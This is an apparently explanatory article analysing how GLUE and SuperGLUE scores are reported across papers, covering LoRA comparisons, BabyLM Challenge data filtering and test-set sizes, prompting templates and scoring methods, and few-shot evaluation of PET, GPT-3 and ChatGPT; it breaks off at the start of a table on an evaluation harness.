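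In the LoRA paper, an asterisk marks results copied from earlier papers. The full fine-tuning scores are among them, so the main comparison is between the LoRA team's own runs and other researchers' runs. For the smaller RoBERTa model, LoRA averages 87.2 across eight tasks and full fine-tuning averages 86.4. LoRA scores 86.6 on RTE and full fine-tuning scores 78.7, which adds about one point to LoRA's lead in the average. Without RTE, full fine-tuning averages 87.4 and LoRA 87.3.

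One copied row may also use different metrics from the other rows. Among the methods for the smaller RoBERTa, BitFit has the highest MRPC score (92.7) but by far the lowest QQP score (84.0). F1 is usually higher than accuracy on MRPC and lower on QQP, so both numbers may be F1, although the caption describes them as accuracy.

A dagger marks runs under stricter conditions that match earlier work on adapters. These runs start training on MRPC, RTE and STS-B from the original pretrained model instead of one already fine-tuned on MNLI, limit inputs to 128 tokens, and use the same batch size for every task. Under these conditions, LoRA's RTE score with the larger RoBERTa falls from 87.4 to 85.2, and its average falls from 89.0 to 88.6.

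Full fine-tuning of the larger RoBERTa averages 88.9, which lies between LoRA's two results. Which result is the fairer comparison depends on how the RoBERTa scores were obtained, and the papers disagree about this. *LoRA* describes the fine-tuning baseline as starting from MNLI. But the baseline's scores match the development medians in *RoBERTa*, which says that those runs used only each task's own training data. If that is right, LoRA's 89.0 benefits from MNLI training that full fine-tuning did not have, and the stricter 88.6 is the fairer comparison. LoRA would then trail by 0.3 points instead of leading by 0.1.

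In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, LoRA with the smaller RoBERTa averaged 69.7% on RTE over 20 runs, 17 points below the 86.6% in the LoRA paper's table and four points below full fine-tuning. Several differences probably contributed to the 17-point gap. Chen and colleagues trained on less RTE data, and their scores had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, which suggests that some runs failed. The original result also benefited from training on MNLI.

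The choice of tasks can also change which method scores higher. Averaged over all 12 GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks that Chen and colleagues used, LoRA beats full fine-tuning by 80.3 to 79.4. Without the three smallest tasks, CB, COPA and WSC, full fine-tuning leads by 84.9 to 83.6.

### GLUE scores in papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use GLUE to compare small language models and methods for adapting them. Recent papers generally leave out WNLI but differ in most other ways.

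*Beyond Higher Rank* (2025) introduced a variant of LoRA called TopLoRA and kept the eight tasks and the metrics of LoRA's table. In *Mixture of Latent Recursions for Low-Rank Adaptation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) re-ran LoRA and TopLoRA on only seven tasks, leaving out RTE. They scored CoLA by accuracy, used combined scores for MRPC, QQP and STS-B, and averaged three runs.

In their results, LoRA with the smaller RoBERTa averages 84.65, compared with 87.2 in the LoRA paper. Its CoLA score is higher, at 77.28 compared with 63.4, but the first figure is accuracy and the second is Matthews correlation, so the difference doesn't show that it judges grammar better. Always answering "acceptable" would give an accuracy of about 70%, and a system with 77.28% accuracy that makes equal numbers of both kinds of error has a Matthews correlation of only about 46.

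Luo and colleagues report an average of 86.51 for their method, MoLR. This is 1.9 points higher than LoRA's average in their table, for which they ran every method themselves. It would look like a loss of 0.7 points if compared with the 87.2 in the original LoRA paper.

Papers on encoders, the family of models that includes BERT, often copy their competitors' scores. *UltraBERT* (2026) takes most of its baselines' GLUE scores from earlier papers, but it also checks its own procedure by re-evaluating the model Ettin. For both sizes of Ettin, the average is within 0.2 points of the published one. This is good evidence that the two procedures are similar, although the larger Ettin's RTE score differs by 1.1 points, or about three answers.

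*ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports the best development score from a search over training settings, with a single seed. For MRPC, STS-B and RTE, fine-tuning starts from a model that combines the pretrained weights with those of a copy fine-tuned on MNLI. The 31-million-parameter English model averages 86.0, compared with 83.5 for an Ettin model of similar size. According to the paper, both scores come from the same procedure, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing either with an arbitrary published score. Both may still be higher than the models would get on new examples.

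*MaBERT* (2026) instead gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, but leaves out STS-B as well as WNLI. One of its tables gives BERT 57.8% on RTE and 78.0% on matched MNLI. The BERT in this table had completed 10% of its planned pretraining, because the paper compares models at several stages. It has the same design as the 2018 BERT but different weights, so the two should be treated as different models.

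Even identical averages can mean different things. *ModernELECTRA* lists 88.4 for ModernBERT-base, a newer encoder with 149 million parameters. XLNet's official score in July 2019 was also 88.4, but it covers nine tasks and comes from ensembles tested on hidden labels, while ModernBERT's is an average of eight development scores. *RoBERTa* lists development scores for a single XLNet model on the same eight tasks, which average 87.4. ModernBERT leads by a point on this closer comparison, although the two papers may still differ in their metrics and in how training runs were selected.

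## What happened when the BabyLM Challenge filtered the tasks by vocabulary?

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) organised the first edition in 2023 and report on it in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while BERT's pretraining text had about 3.3 billion. Models in the Strict track could therefore train on at most 100 million words, and those in Strict-Small on at most 10 million. A third track, Loose, had the 100-million-word limit but also allowed material other than language, such as images or music.

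More than half of the text the organisers supplied is transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles, and about 40% is meant for children or suitable for them. The organisers tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which a model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. To test language understanding, they fine-tuned the models on ten GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, which counted for 30% of the overall score.

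Many of these tasks use news reports or Wikipedia articles, which use very different vocabulary from subtitles and children's stories. To avoid testing models on words they had never seen, the organisers removed every example containing a word that appears less than twice in the 10-million-word corpus.

### What the filter removed

The organisers filtered both the training and test examples. The test labels for GLUE and SuperGLUE are private, so BabyLM's test examples almost certainly come from the official development sets.

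| Task | Official training set | BabyLM 2023 training set | Official development set | BabyLM 2023 test set | Share of development set kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,551 | 8,164 | 1,043 | 1,019 | 98% |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 50,528 | 872 | 508 | 58% |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 1,579 | 408 | 177 | 43% |
| QQP | 363,846 | 243,498 | 40,430 | 26,889 | 67% |
| MNLI matched | 392,702 | 259,780 | 9,815 | 6,562 | 67% |
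| MNLI mismatched | same as matched | same as matched | 9,832 | 6,284 | 64% |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 43,917 | 5,463 | 2,286 | 42% |
| RTE | 2,490 | 858 | 277 | 99 | 36% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 2,072 | 3,270 | 723 | 22% |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 4,637 | 4,848 | 913 | 19% |
| WSC | 554 | 487 | 104 | 83 | 80% |

BoolQ and MultiRC lost the most because their texts are long and a single rare word removes an example. If 99% of the words in ordinary text passed the filter and rare words were spread at random, an example with *n* words would have a 0.99ⁿ probability of surviving. That is 90% for 10 words but 37% for 100, which is about the length of the average BoolQ passage.

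SST-2 fits the same pattern. The filter kept 75% of its training examples but only 58% of its development examples, probably because many training examples are short fragments.

CoLA lost almost nothing. Its sentences are short, and its creators had already replaced rare words by hand.

In MultiRC, the filter removes every question about a passage that contains even one rare word. The official development set has about 58 suggested answers per passage, so the 913 that remain would come from about 16 of the 83 passages. A model that misreads one of these passages could get dozens of answers wrong.

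Warstadt and colleagues point out that the filter controls only for vocabulary, and that the tasks still differ from the pretraining text in sentence length, grammar and style. But the filter also made the average example shorter. It removed news reports that name an obscure person or place, and encyclopedia passages with technical terms. Short texts in familiar words are probably easier to understand, but the filter leaves a model far fewer examples to learn from, so the filtered tasks could be easier or harder than the originals.

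### Missing tasks and different metrics

The organisers left out two GLUE tasks, STS-B and WNLI, and four SuperGLUE tasks: CB, COPA, ReCoRD and WiC. The organisers averaged 11 scores for the ten remaining tasks because they counted MNLI's matched and mismatched accuracies separately, unlike in the official GLUE average.

Some of the metrics are different too. Ecosyste.ms' *2024 BabyLM Challenge Evaluation Pipeline*, a copy of the instructions for the organisers' evaluation code, lists those for the second edition:

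| Task | Official metric | BabyLM 2024 metric |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Matthews correlation | Matthews correlation |
| MRPC, QQP | average of accuracy and F1 | F1 |
| MultiRC | average of F1 and exact match | accuracy on individual answers |
| All others | accuracy | accuracy |

The organisers probably also used the Matthews correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, for CoLA in 2023. The published CoLA results for that year include 0.00 and 0.15. These can hardly be accuracies, since a system that always answers "acceptable" is right about 70% of the time.

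### What the reference models show

Warstadt and colleagues also ran the same evaluation on two models pretrained on far more text, RoBERTa-base (the smaller version of RoBERTa) and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 was given examples of each GLUE or SuperGLUE task in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned. The table compares both models with ELC-BERT, which won the Strict track, and with the organisers' best baseline for that track.

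| Model | Pretraining text | Average of GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks | RTE | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa-base | its full original corpus | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ELC-BERT | at most 100 million words | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| OPT-125M baseline | at most 100 million words | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

(A more detailed table in the same paper gives averages of 0.83 for Llama 2 and 0.78 for RoBERTa-base, probably because it cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding.)

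The comparison between ELC-BERT and RoBERTa-base is fair because both models had the same filtered training and test examples. It suggests that a model can do almost as well on these tasks with a small fraction of RoBERTa's pretraining text. ELC-BERT still needed a lot of computation. Its developers trained it for more than 450 passes through the corpus, and the organisers estimate that it processed about as many samples as BERT.

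Llama 2 leads ELC-BERT by six points, but this comparison is harder to interpret because Llama 2 was prompted and ELC-BERT was fine-tuned. Llama 2 might have scored differently with fine-tuning.

Warstadt and colleagues also write that the winning submissions outperformed models trained on trillions of words. That is true of ELC-BERT's overall score, which was 0.74 compared with 0.71 for Llama 2, but not of its average on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. Most of its overall lead comes from MSGS, which tests whether a model bases its generalisations on grammar or on surface features such as the presence of the word "the". ELC-BERT scored 0.47 on MSGS and Llama 2 scored 0.26. MSGS makes up 20% of the overall score, so this difference adds about 0.04 to ELC-BERT's lead, while its lower average on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks reduces the lead by about 0.02.

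#### RoBERTa-base on both versions

RoBERTa-base also has scores on the unfiltered development sets, and comparing them with its BabyLM scores gives some idea of how much the filtering matters. With full fine-tuning, it averages 86.4 on eight GLUE tasks in the *LoRA* paper's table and scores 78.7 on RTE. In BabyLM it averages 79 and scores 61 on RTE (61 of 99 correct). It had about a third of the usual RTE training data, which probably explains part of the 18-point drop. The training settings and the choice of test examples may also have contributed.

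Adding seven points to a BabyLM average does not give a reliable estimate of a GLUE score. The two averages cover different tasks, and the difference for RTE alone is more than twice that seven-point gap. Another model might also lose more or less than RoBERTa-base when it has fewer examples to learn from.

RoBERTa-base probably did no better on WSC than a model that always gives the same answer. Its score of 0.61 corresponds to 51 correct answers out of 83, and six other systems in the paper's detailed table have the same score. Most likely, the correct answer is "no" for 51 of the examples, and all seven models answered "no" every time or almost every time.

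### The human score in the organisers' figure

In their description of the evaluation data, Warstadt and colleagues warn that BabyLM results cannot be directly compared with earlier results on the full datasets, and that they "can only compare between models evaluated on our version of these tasks".

Their main figure nevertheless includes a line for human performance on GLUE, taken from Nangia and Bowman, who tested people on samples of the unfiltered tasks. Discussing the figure, Warstadt and colleagues describe many BabyLM models as very close to human-level performance on BLiMP and GLUE.

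For GLUE, the figure compares scores in a way that the organisers rule out. Nangia and Bowman's estimate of human performance, 87.1, covers all nine GLUE tasks, while BabyLM's average omits two of these and adds three from SuperGLUE. Warstadt and colleagues did not test people on the filtered examples, where people might do better because the texts are shorter and the words more familiar. Even if the two scores were comparable, the best submission's 0.79 (79 out of 100) would be about eight points below the human estimate.

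Later in the same discussion, the organisers conclude more cautiously that no model has reached the human level, although they expect one to within a few years. They base this mainly on BLiMP, where the best model scored about three points below people. They found high GLUE scores less surprising, because fine-tuning gives the models additional data.

### The 2024 edition: half-size test sets

For the second edition, the organisers announced a new filter that kept an example only if each of its words occurred at least twice in the 10-million-word corpus and at least twice in the corpus for a new track that combined text with images (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*). Participants could also use their own training text in 2024, so an example that passed the filter could now contain words that a particular model had never seen.

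Mueller and colleagues repeat the warning about the full datasets and add that the results can't be directly compared with those from 2023, although they believe the tests overlap a lot.

They present a table of the dataset sizes as showing what remained after filtering. For the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, however, the numbers do not look like the result of a vocabulary filter. The training sets all have their full official sizes. Each of the 11 test sets is exactly half the size of the official development set, rounded up where necessary:

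| Task | Official development set | BabyLM 2023 test set | BabyLM 2024 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | 1,019 | 522 |
| MRPC | 408 | 177 | 204 |
| RTE | 277 | 99 | 139 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 723 | 1,635 |
| MultiRC | 4,848 | 913 | 2,424 |
| WSC | 104 | 83 | 52 |

The organisers most likely split the development sets in two and left these tasks unfiltered, because a filter would not remove half of every development set and nothing from any training set. The published scores fit the new sizes. GPT-BERT, which won both text-only tracks, scored 69.1% on RTE in the Strict track, which is 96 correct answers out of 139. That score is impossible with 99 examples, where the nearest possible scores are 68.7% and 69.7%.

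The evaluation code saves a model at several points during fine-tuning and reports the score of the version that does best on validation data. A split would also let the organisers choose that version on one half of the development set and score it on the other, so that they don't use the same examples for both.

The BabyLM organizers do seem to have filtered the grammar tests. One test, on word order in questions, had 4,099 examples in 2023 and 3,867 in 2024.

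#### Did models improve between 2023 and 2024?

Despite their warning, Mueller and colleagues compare the two years and conclude that the best models improved. Part of their evidence is that seven Strict-Small models scored above 70 on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, up from five the year before. They suggest that better pretraining data explains some of the improvement.

Larger fine-tuning sets could also have raised the scores. In 2024, RTE had almost three times as many training examples as in 2023, BoolQ more than four times as many and MultiRC almost six times as many. A 2023 model might therefore have scored higher on the 2024 evaluation without any change to its pretraining. Running one through that evaluation would show how much of the improvement came from the new data.

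GPT-BERT averaged 81.5 in the Strict track, about 3.5 points more than ELC-BERT averaged in 2023. About a third of that difference comes from WSC, where GPT-BERT answered 39 of 52 examples correctly and ELC-BERT answered 52 of 83.

#### How small tests and F1 affect the average

WSC can change how two models' averages compare even when neither model has learned the task. The two Strict-Small baselines for 2024, BabyLlama and LTG-BERT, scored 38.5% and 61.5% on it, or 20 and 32 correct answers out of 52. These counts add up to 52, as they would if BabyLlama always answered "yes" and LTG-BERT always answered "no". The difference raises LTG-BERT's average by 2.1 points relative to BabyLlama's.

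QQP has a larger effect in the other direction. In the results that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, BabyLlama has an F1 of 83.6 on QQP and LTG-BERT has 34.2. This gap lowers LTG-BERT's average by 4.5 points relative to BabyLlama's, which is more than BabyLlama's overall lead of 3.0 points (63.3 to 60.3). The official GLUE metric would probably have reduced the QQP gap, because it also counts accuracy, and a model that misses most duplicates can still classify most pairs correctly.

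### A BabyLM score next to BERT's

The individual task scores show why it is misleading to compare GPT-BERT's average of 81.5 with BERT's official GLUE score of 80.5. GPT-BERT's slightly higher score would otherwise be remarkable for a model pretrained on at most 100 million words of text. BERT's scores here are official test results for GLUE or SuperGLUE.

| Task | GPT-BERT, BabyLM 2024 | BERT, official |
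|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| RTE | 69.1 | 70.1 |
| BoolQ | 78.4 | 77.4 |
| WSC | 75.0 | 64.3 |
| QQP | 89.1 | 72.1 |
| MultiRC | 73.3 | 47.0 |

GPT-BERT's largest apparent leads over BERT, on QQP and MultiRC, are not good evidence that it is the better model. Both QQP scores are F1, but the official test set has fewer duplicate question pairs, which lowers F1 for every model. On MultiRC, BERT's 47.0 is the average of F1 and exact match, while GPT-BERT's 73.3 is the share of individual answers it judged correctly.

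GPT-BERT and BERT score within two points of each other on MNLI, RTE and BoolQ, where both scores are accuracies. This suggests that they perform fairly similarly on these tasks, but a one-point difference on RTE is far too small to rank them when one of the test sets has 139 examples.

### The 2025 edition: fewer tasks and less training data

For the third edition, the organisers rewrote the evaluation code and reduced the compute needed for fine-tuning. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists seven remaining tasks: BoolQ, MultiRC, RTE, WSC, MRPC, QQP and MNLI. When models' scores on two tasks were consistently highly correlated, as with MNLI and QNLI, the organisers dropped one of them. They also dropped CoLA and SST-2.

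Dropping tasks changes a model's average even if its answers stay the same. On these seven tasks, counting only the matched version of MNLI, GPT-BERT's 2024 Strict average would fall from 81.5 to 80.6, while BabyLlama's Strict-Small average would rise from 63.3 to 64.5.

The organisers also cut every training set with more than 10,000 examples to a random sample of that size. MNLI has 392,702 official training examples, so models learn from about 2.5% of them. QQP shrank almost as much, and MultiRC lost nearly two thirds of its examples.

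Charpentier and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning existing models on different random samples. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so the smaller training sets still seem suitable for comparing models within one edition. A stable ranking does not make the scores comparable with earlier ones, because the ranking would stay the same even if every model lost ten points.

The new code also has a "fast" version with 20% of the data for each task. Participants had to submit models saved at several points during pretraining, and only the final model needed the full evaluation.

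Charpentier and colleagues again include lines for people and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in their GLUE figure, and this time conclude that BabyLM models still fall short of both. This does not necessarily mean that models got worse after the near-human results of 2023, because three of the seven tasks in the 2025 average are not part of GLUE, and models had far less data for fine-tuning on MNLI and QQP.

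### The 2026 edition: seven tasks again

*BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), the call for papers for the fourth edition, adds a multilingual track to Strict and Strict-Small. Meyer (2026) reports in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* that the organisers kept the seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks from 2025 for the two English tracks. Meyer's models learn how to divide words into smaller units during pretraining instead of using a fixed method.

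Meyer's results suggest that the test sets are still the same size as in 2024. Every RTE score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 139, and every WSC score to a whole number out of 52. The scores for always giving the most common answer on BoolQ and MRPC, 64.04% and 68.14%, also match test sets of 1,635 and 204 examples.

These majority-class baselines average 57.7, which is effectively where the scale starts. The best model in Meyer's comparison, a DeBERTa model with a fixed vocabulary, averages 70.9. On WSC, six of the eight models got 33 of the 52 examples right, one more than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on MNLI is 62.6%, compared with 85.2% for GPT-BERT in 2024. If the limit of 10,000 training examples still applies, it probably explains much of that difference.

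Meyer compares the new models only with baselines from the same edition, including DeBERTa models pretrained for the purpose. Even so, the MRPC results seem to mix two metrics. The DeBERTa baseline scored 84.80% in the Strict track, which could be accuracy, since 173 correct answers out of 204 test examples gives that figure. Meyer's own DeBERTa-based model scored 90.54%, which is probably F1, since no whole number of correct answers out of 204 gives that figure.

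It is possible to work out the accuracy that such an F1 implies. The majority-class score of 68.14% means that 139 of the 204 pairs are equivalent. The only way to get an F1 of 90.54 is then to identify 134 of these pairs correctly and make 28 errors in total:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 134}{2 \times 134 + 28} \approx 0.9054, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{204 - 28}{204} \approx 0.863$$

If so, the new model leads the DeBERTa baseline on MRPC by about 1.5 points of accuracy instead of the 5.7 points the table suggests.

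## What changes when a model gets only a few examples or a prompt?

BERT's GLUE and SuperGLUE scores come from fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. Since 2020 many researchers have instead used prompting, in which they write the task out as text and take the model's continuation as its answer. The prompt may contain no solved examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot) or a few dozen (few-shot), and the weights stay the same, as with Llama 2 in BabyLM. A prompted model has not seen thousands of labelled examples, so its score depends more on how the researchers word the task and turn its output into a label.

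### Generating an answer or comparing options

A template is a piece of text with slots for the parts of an example, such as RTE's premise and hypothesis. Researchers also choose answer words to stand for the labels. They can then let the model write freely and have a program search the text for an answer, or calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and take the highest.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used both methods to test GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT. When they compared options, they usually averaged the log probability over the option's *n* tokens:

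$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(o_i \mid \text{prompt}, o_1, \ldots, o_{i-1})$$

Other researchers leave out the 1/*n* and use the plain sum, as in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which tests models on other multiple-choice benchmarks. The sum penalizes long options, because each extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1.

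The options can be longer than a single word. For ReCoRD, Brown and colleagues compared whole sentences, each with a different name filled in. For MultiRC, they compared "[True]" and "[False]" in front of the suggested answer. For WSC, GPT-3 had to write the noun that the pronoun refers to, although the official task is a yes/no question about a given noun.

### One RTE example in two templates

One RTE premise concerns a bet about the top quark, a particle discovered in 1995. The hypothesis is that the top quark is the last of six kinds of quark predicted by the standard model of physics. The correct label is "not entailment", because the premise does not mention the other quarks. Here are two ways to present the example, the second from *MEPT* (2025):

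| | GPT-3's template | *MEPT*'s template |
|---|---|---|
| Text | [premise] question: [hypothesis] True or False? answer: | rte sentence1: [premise] sentence2: [hypothesis] |
| Answer words | True, False | entailment, not_entailment |

The question in GPT-3's template differs slightly from RTE's. The hypothesis is true in physics, so a model that relies on prior knowledge instead of the premise will output "True" and be wrong. Solved examples in the prompt can show that "False" also covers claims the premise does not support. *MEPT*'s template has more precise answer words but doesn't explain the task, so it suits a model that will train on many examples in the same format.

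The scoring method can also decide the result. Suppose that a model splits "entailment" into two tokens and "not_entailment" into four, with these invented probabilities:

| Option | Probability of each token | Product | Average per token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 0.02, 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| not_entailment | 0.03, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.34 |

Summing the log probabilities selects the option with the larger product, "entailment", which is wrong. Averaging them selects "not_entailment". If the model instead writes its own answer, such as "The text doesn't say", a program that accepts only the exact label would mark it wrong.

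Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested more than 30 templates and 13 sets of answer words on RTE. They fine-tuned most of their models on a few examples and prompted GPT-3. Given a few examples, models did about as well with irrelevant templates as with sensible instructions. One irrelevant template put a sentence about boiling bonito flakes between the premise and the hypothesis. The answer words mattered more than the meaning of the template, and "yes" and "no" worked best. A good RTE score is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the instructions in its prompt.

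Newer models may be less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the variation in scores to two scoring methods, comparing the probabilities of the answer options and strict answer matching, which rejects correct answers in unexpected words. Published scores that use either method can still vary with the template.

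### GPT-3 and PET with 32 examples

GPT-3 scored 71.8 on the SuperGLUE test sets with 32 solved examples per task in its prompts, compared with 69.0 for a BERT model fine-tuned on the full training sets. A few months later, Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, beat GPT-3 with a model 785 times smaller. They used ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 223 million parameters, and a method called pattern-exploiting training (PET), which has three steps:

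1. Write several templates for the task. For each one, fine-tune three copies of ALBERT to fill a gap in the template with the right answer word, using the 32 labelled examples.
2. Have all these models together label a larger set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a single ordinary classifier on the result.

A variant, iPET, repeats the labelling and retraining several times. Schick and Schütze released their data as FewGLUE, which has 32 randomly chosen labelled examples for each SuperGLUE task and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. These are the test results:

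| Task | GPT-3 | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| CB (accuracy / F1) | 75.6 / 52.0 | 87.2 / 60.2 | 88.8 / 79.9 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| WiC | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| MultiRC (exact match / F1) | 30.5 / 75.4 | 36.4 / 76.6 | 31.7 / 74.1 |
| ReCoRD (exact match / F1) | 90.2 / 91.1 | 85.4 / 85.9 | 85.4 / 85.9 |
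| **Average** | **71.8** | **74.0** | **75.4** |

The averages follow the official formula and can be compared as scores of whole systems. CB, which has 250 test examples, accounts for 2.6 points of iPET's 3.6-point lead. All three systems perform at chance on WiC. The best system trained on the full training sets, the 11-billion-parameter T5, scored 89.3.

The results don't show that ALBERT is a better model than GPT-3, because several other things differed.

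**Choice of examples.** PET used the same 32 examples throughout each task. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a newly drawn set for each test question, except on WSC and MultiRC. RTE has 3,000 test questions and only 2,490 training examples, so nearly every training example must have appeared in some prompt, although GPT-3 could not carry anything over from one prompt to the next. Drawing new examples each time averages out lucky and unlucky sets, but PET's score depended on a single set. With three different random training sets, PET's average development score on CB, RTE and MultiRC without step 3 was 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6. GPT-3 averaged 65.4 on the same tasks.

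GPT-3 may also have had fewer than 32 examples on some tasks. It could process only 2,048 tokens at once, and 32 BoolQ passages of average length would take about 3,500. Schick and Schütze point out that 32 examples do not fit for some tasks, although Brown and colleagues report using 32 for every task.

PET used unlabelled data and GPT-3 did not, but this probably doesn't explain ordinary PET's lead. Ordinary PET needs unlabelled data only for its final classifier, and skipping that classifier raised the average on the same three tasks from 66.6 to 68.0, though it meant running many models instead of one. iPET does need unlabelled data for its repeated rounds of training.

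Unlike prompting, PET changes the model's weights. Schick and Schütze compared the two on XLNet because ALBERT could not process a prompt with 32 examples. With PET, XLNet's accuracy was 60.4% on RTE and 88.7% on CB, compared with 49.5% and 56.3% with prompting.

When Schick and Schütze ran PET with GPT-3's templates, its RTE accuracy rose from 69.8% to 71.8%, but its MultiRC score, the average of exact match and F1, fell from 57.6 to 46.9. Using both sets of templates gave better results on the two tasks than either set alone.

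### Were these results really few-shot?

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that many "few-shot" systems depended on far more labelled data than their training sets contained. Researchers had chosen prompts, stopping points and other settings by checking them on large development sets. BoolQ's development set has 3,270 labelled examples, about 100 times as many as the 32 that a few-shot model supposedly learns from. Researchers who really had only 32 could not choose settings this way, and if they had thousands, they could train on them.

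Perez and colleagues reserve "true few-shot learning" for cases where the few training examples are also the only data for choosing settings. The usual way to choose settings from these examples is cross-validation, which trains the model with each setting on some of the examples, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different examples held out.

Cross-validation often picked a worse-than-average prompt when it had five examples for each of RTE, CB and WiC and only three or four candidate prompts. For GPT-3 on CB, the chosen prompt had a 20% chance of being 15 points less accurate than the average prompt.

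They also tested ADAPET, another method based on ALBERT and the leading few-shot system on SuperGLUE at the time. They tried 16 combinations of when to stop training and what share of the words to hide during training, and repeated the experiment with four sets of 32 examples.

| How they chose ADAPET's settings | Average on the SuperGLUE development sets |
|---|---|
| Best result on the development sets | 77.2 |
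| No choice (mean of all combinations) | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length, a relative of cross-validation | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Worst result on the development sets | 69.4 |

ADAPET's published development score was 77.3, ahead of iPET (76.8) and PET (74.1). With cross-validation it falls behind both, so much of its apparent progress came from tuning. The comparison with PET is not perfectly even, because PET's score comes from a single set of 32 examples. Like other scores tuned on the development sets, the 77.2 also includes some luck.

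Perez and colleagues recommend counting as training data every example that influenced any decision. By this rule, a model given 32 RTE examples has used 309 if its developers tuned its prompt on the whole development set of 277. The number of examples in the prompt is one such decision. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) uses a different number for each task in its main results, but the same number for all tasks in a separate comparison with GPT-3.

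#### Replies to the criticism

Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that PET does not need to find the best prompt because it combines several. They wrote 23 templates for each of three text-classification datasets, avoiding GLUE and SuperGLUE because those tasks differ so much from practical uses. PET outperformed even the best single template. Four templates worked almost as well as all 23, and results barely changed when more than half of the templates contained random words.

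PET scored 69.6 on RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with 50 labelled examples each, no development set and private test labels. GPT-3 scored 62.7 and people without specialist training scored 73.5. About six months after the PET result, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reported 75.8 for T-Few, the first method to pass the human score.

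These results are good evidence that few-shot learning can work without a large development set for the task. They don't show how much tuning contributed to earlier SuperGLUE scores. PET's RAFT score also depended on training its final classifier on the unlabelled test inputs, which RAFT allows and SuperGLUE forbids.

### ChatGPT on 50 examples per task

*Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models on GLUE. Running ChatGPT on GLUE's 425,000 test examples was impractical, so the researchers drew a random sample from the development sets instead. They left out WNLI and took 25 examples of each label, which makes 50 for most tasks and 75 for MNLI. For STS-B, they took 50 examples. ChatGPT was given a zero-shot prompt for each task, while the BERT and RoBERTa models had been fine-tuned on the full training sets.

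| Model | Average of eight tasks | MRPC accuracy | MNLI matched / mismatched | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 78.7 | 66.0 | 89.3 / 81.3 | 88.0 |
| Smaller BERT | 79.2 | 90.0 | 82.7 / 82.7 | 70.0 |
| Larger BERT | 85.4 | 92.0 | 82.7 / 88.0 | 82.0 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 87.8 | 92.0 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 84.0 |

Each answer on a 50-example task is worth two points of accuracy, so two more correct answers would have put ChatGPT ahead of the smaller BERT. ChatGPT led RoBERTa by two answers on RTE and one on matched MNLI, and it had the lowest score of all on mismatched MNLI. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it beat all the fine-tuned models on inference by a large margin.

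The sample is also a poor guide to official scores. The larger BERT got 82.0% of these 50 RTE examples right, compared with 70.1% on the official test set.

Taking equal numbers of each label changed the results too. ChatGPT recognised 88% of the equivalent pairs in MRPC but only 44% of the others, which gives 66% accuracy when the two kinds are equally common. In the full dataset, 68% of the pairs are equivalent. With that mix, the same error rates would give

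$$0.68 \times 88 + 0.32 \times 44 \approx 73.9$$

F1 would rise from 72.1 to about 82.1. Making this correction only on MRPC for both models would change their averages to 79.8 for ChatGPT and 79.3 for the smaller BERT, reversing their order. Other tasks would need similar corrections, so these averages do not show which model would score higher on GLUE.

ChatGPT's average also varied with the prompt, from 78.5 with one solved example to 83.8 with five and 86.2 when the five examples included written reasoning. These averages all come from the same small sample and are not GLUE scores.

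### What evaluation software measures

Many researchers now test prompted models with ready-made software that fills in the templates, queries the model and calculates the metrics. One widely used program is the Language Model Evaluation Harness. A copy of its task list on Ecosyste.ms shows that it uses the development sets, and that its metrics match the official ones only in part:

| Task | Official task score | Harness metrics | Examples in the harness |
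|---|---|---|---|
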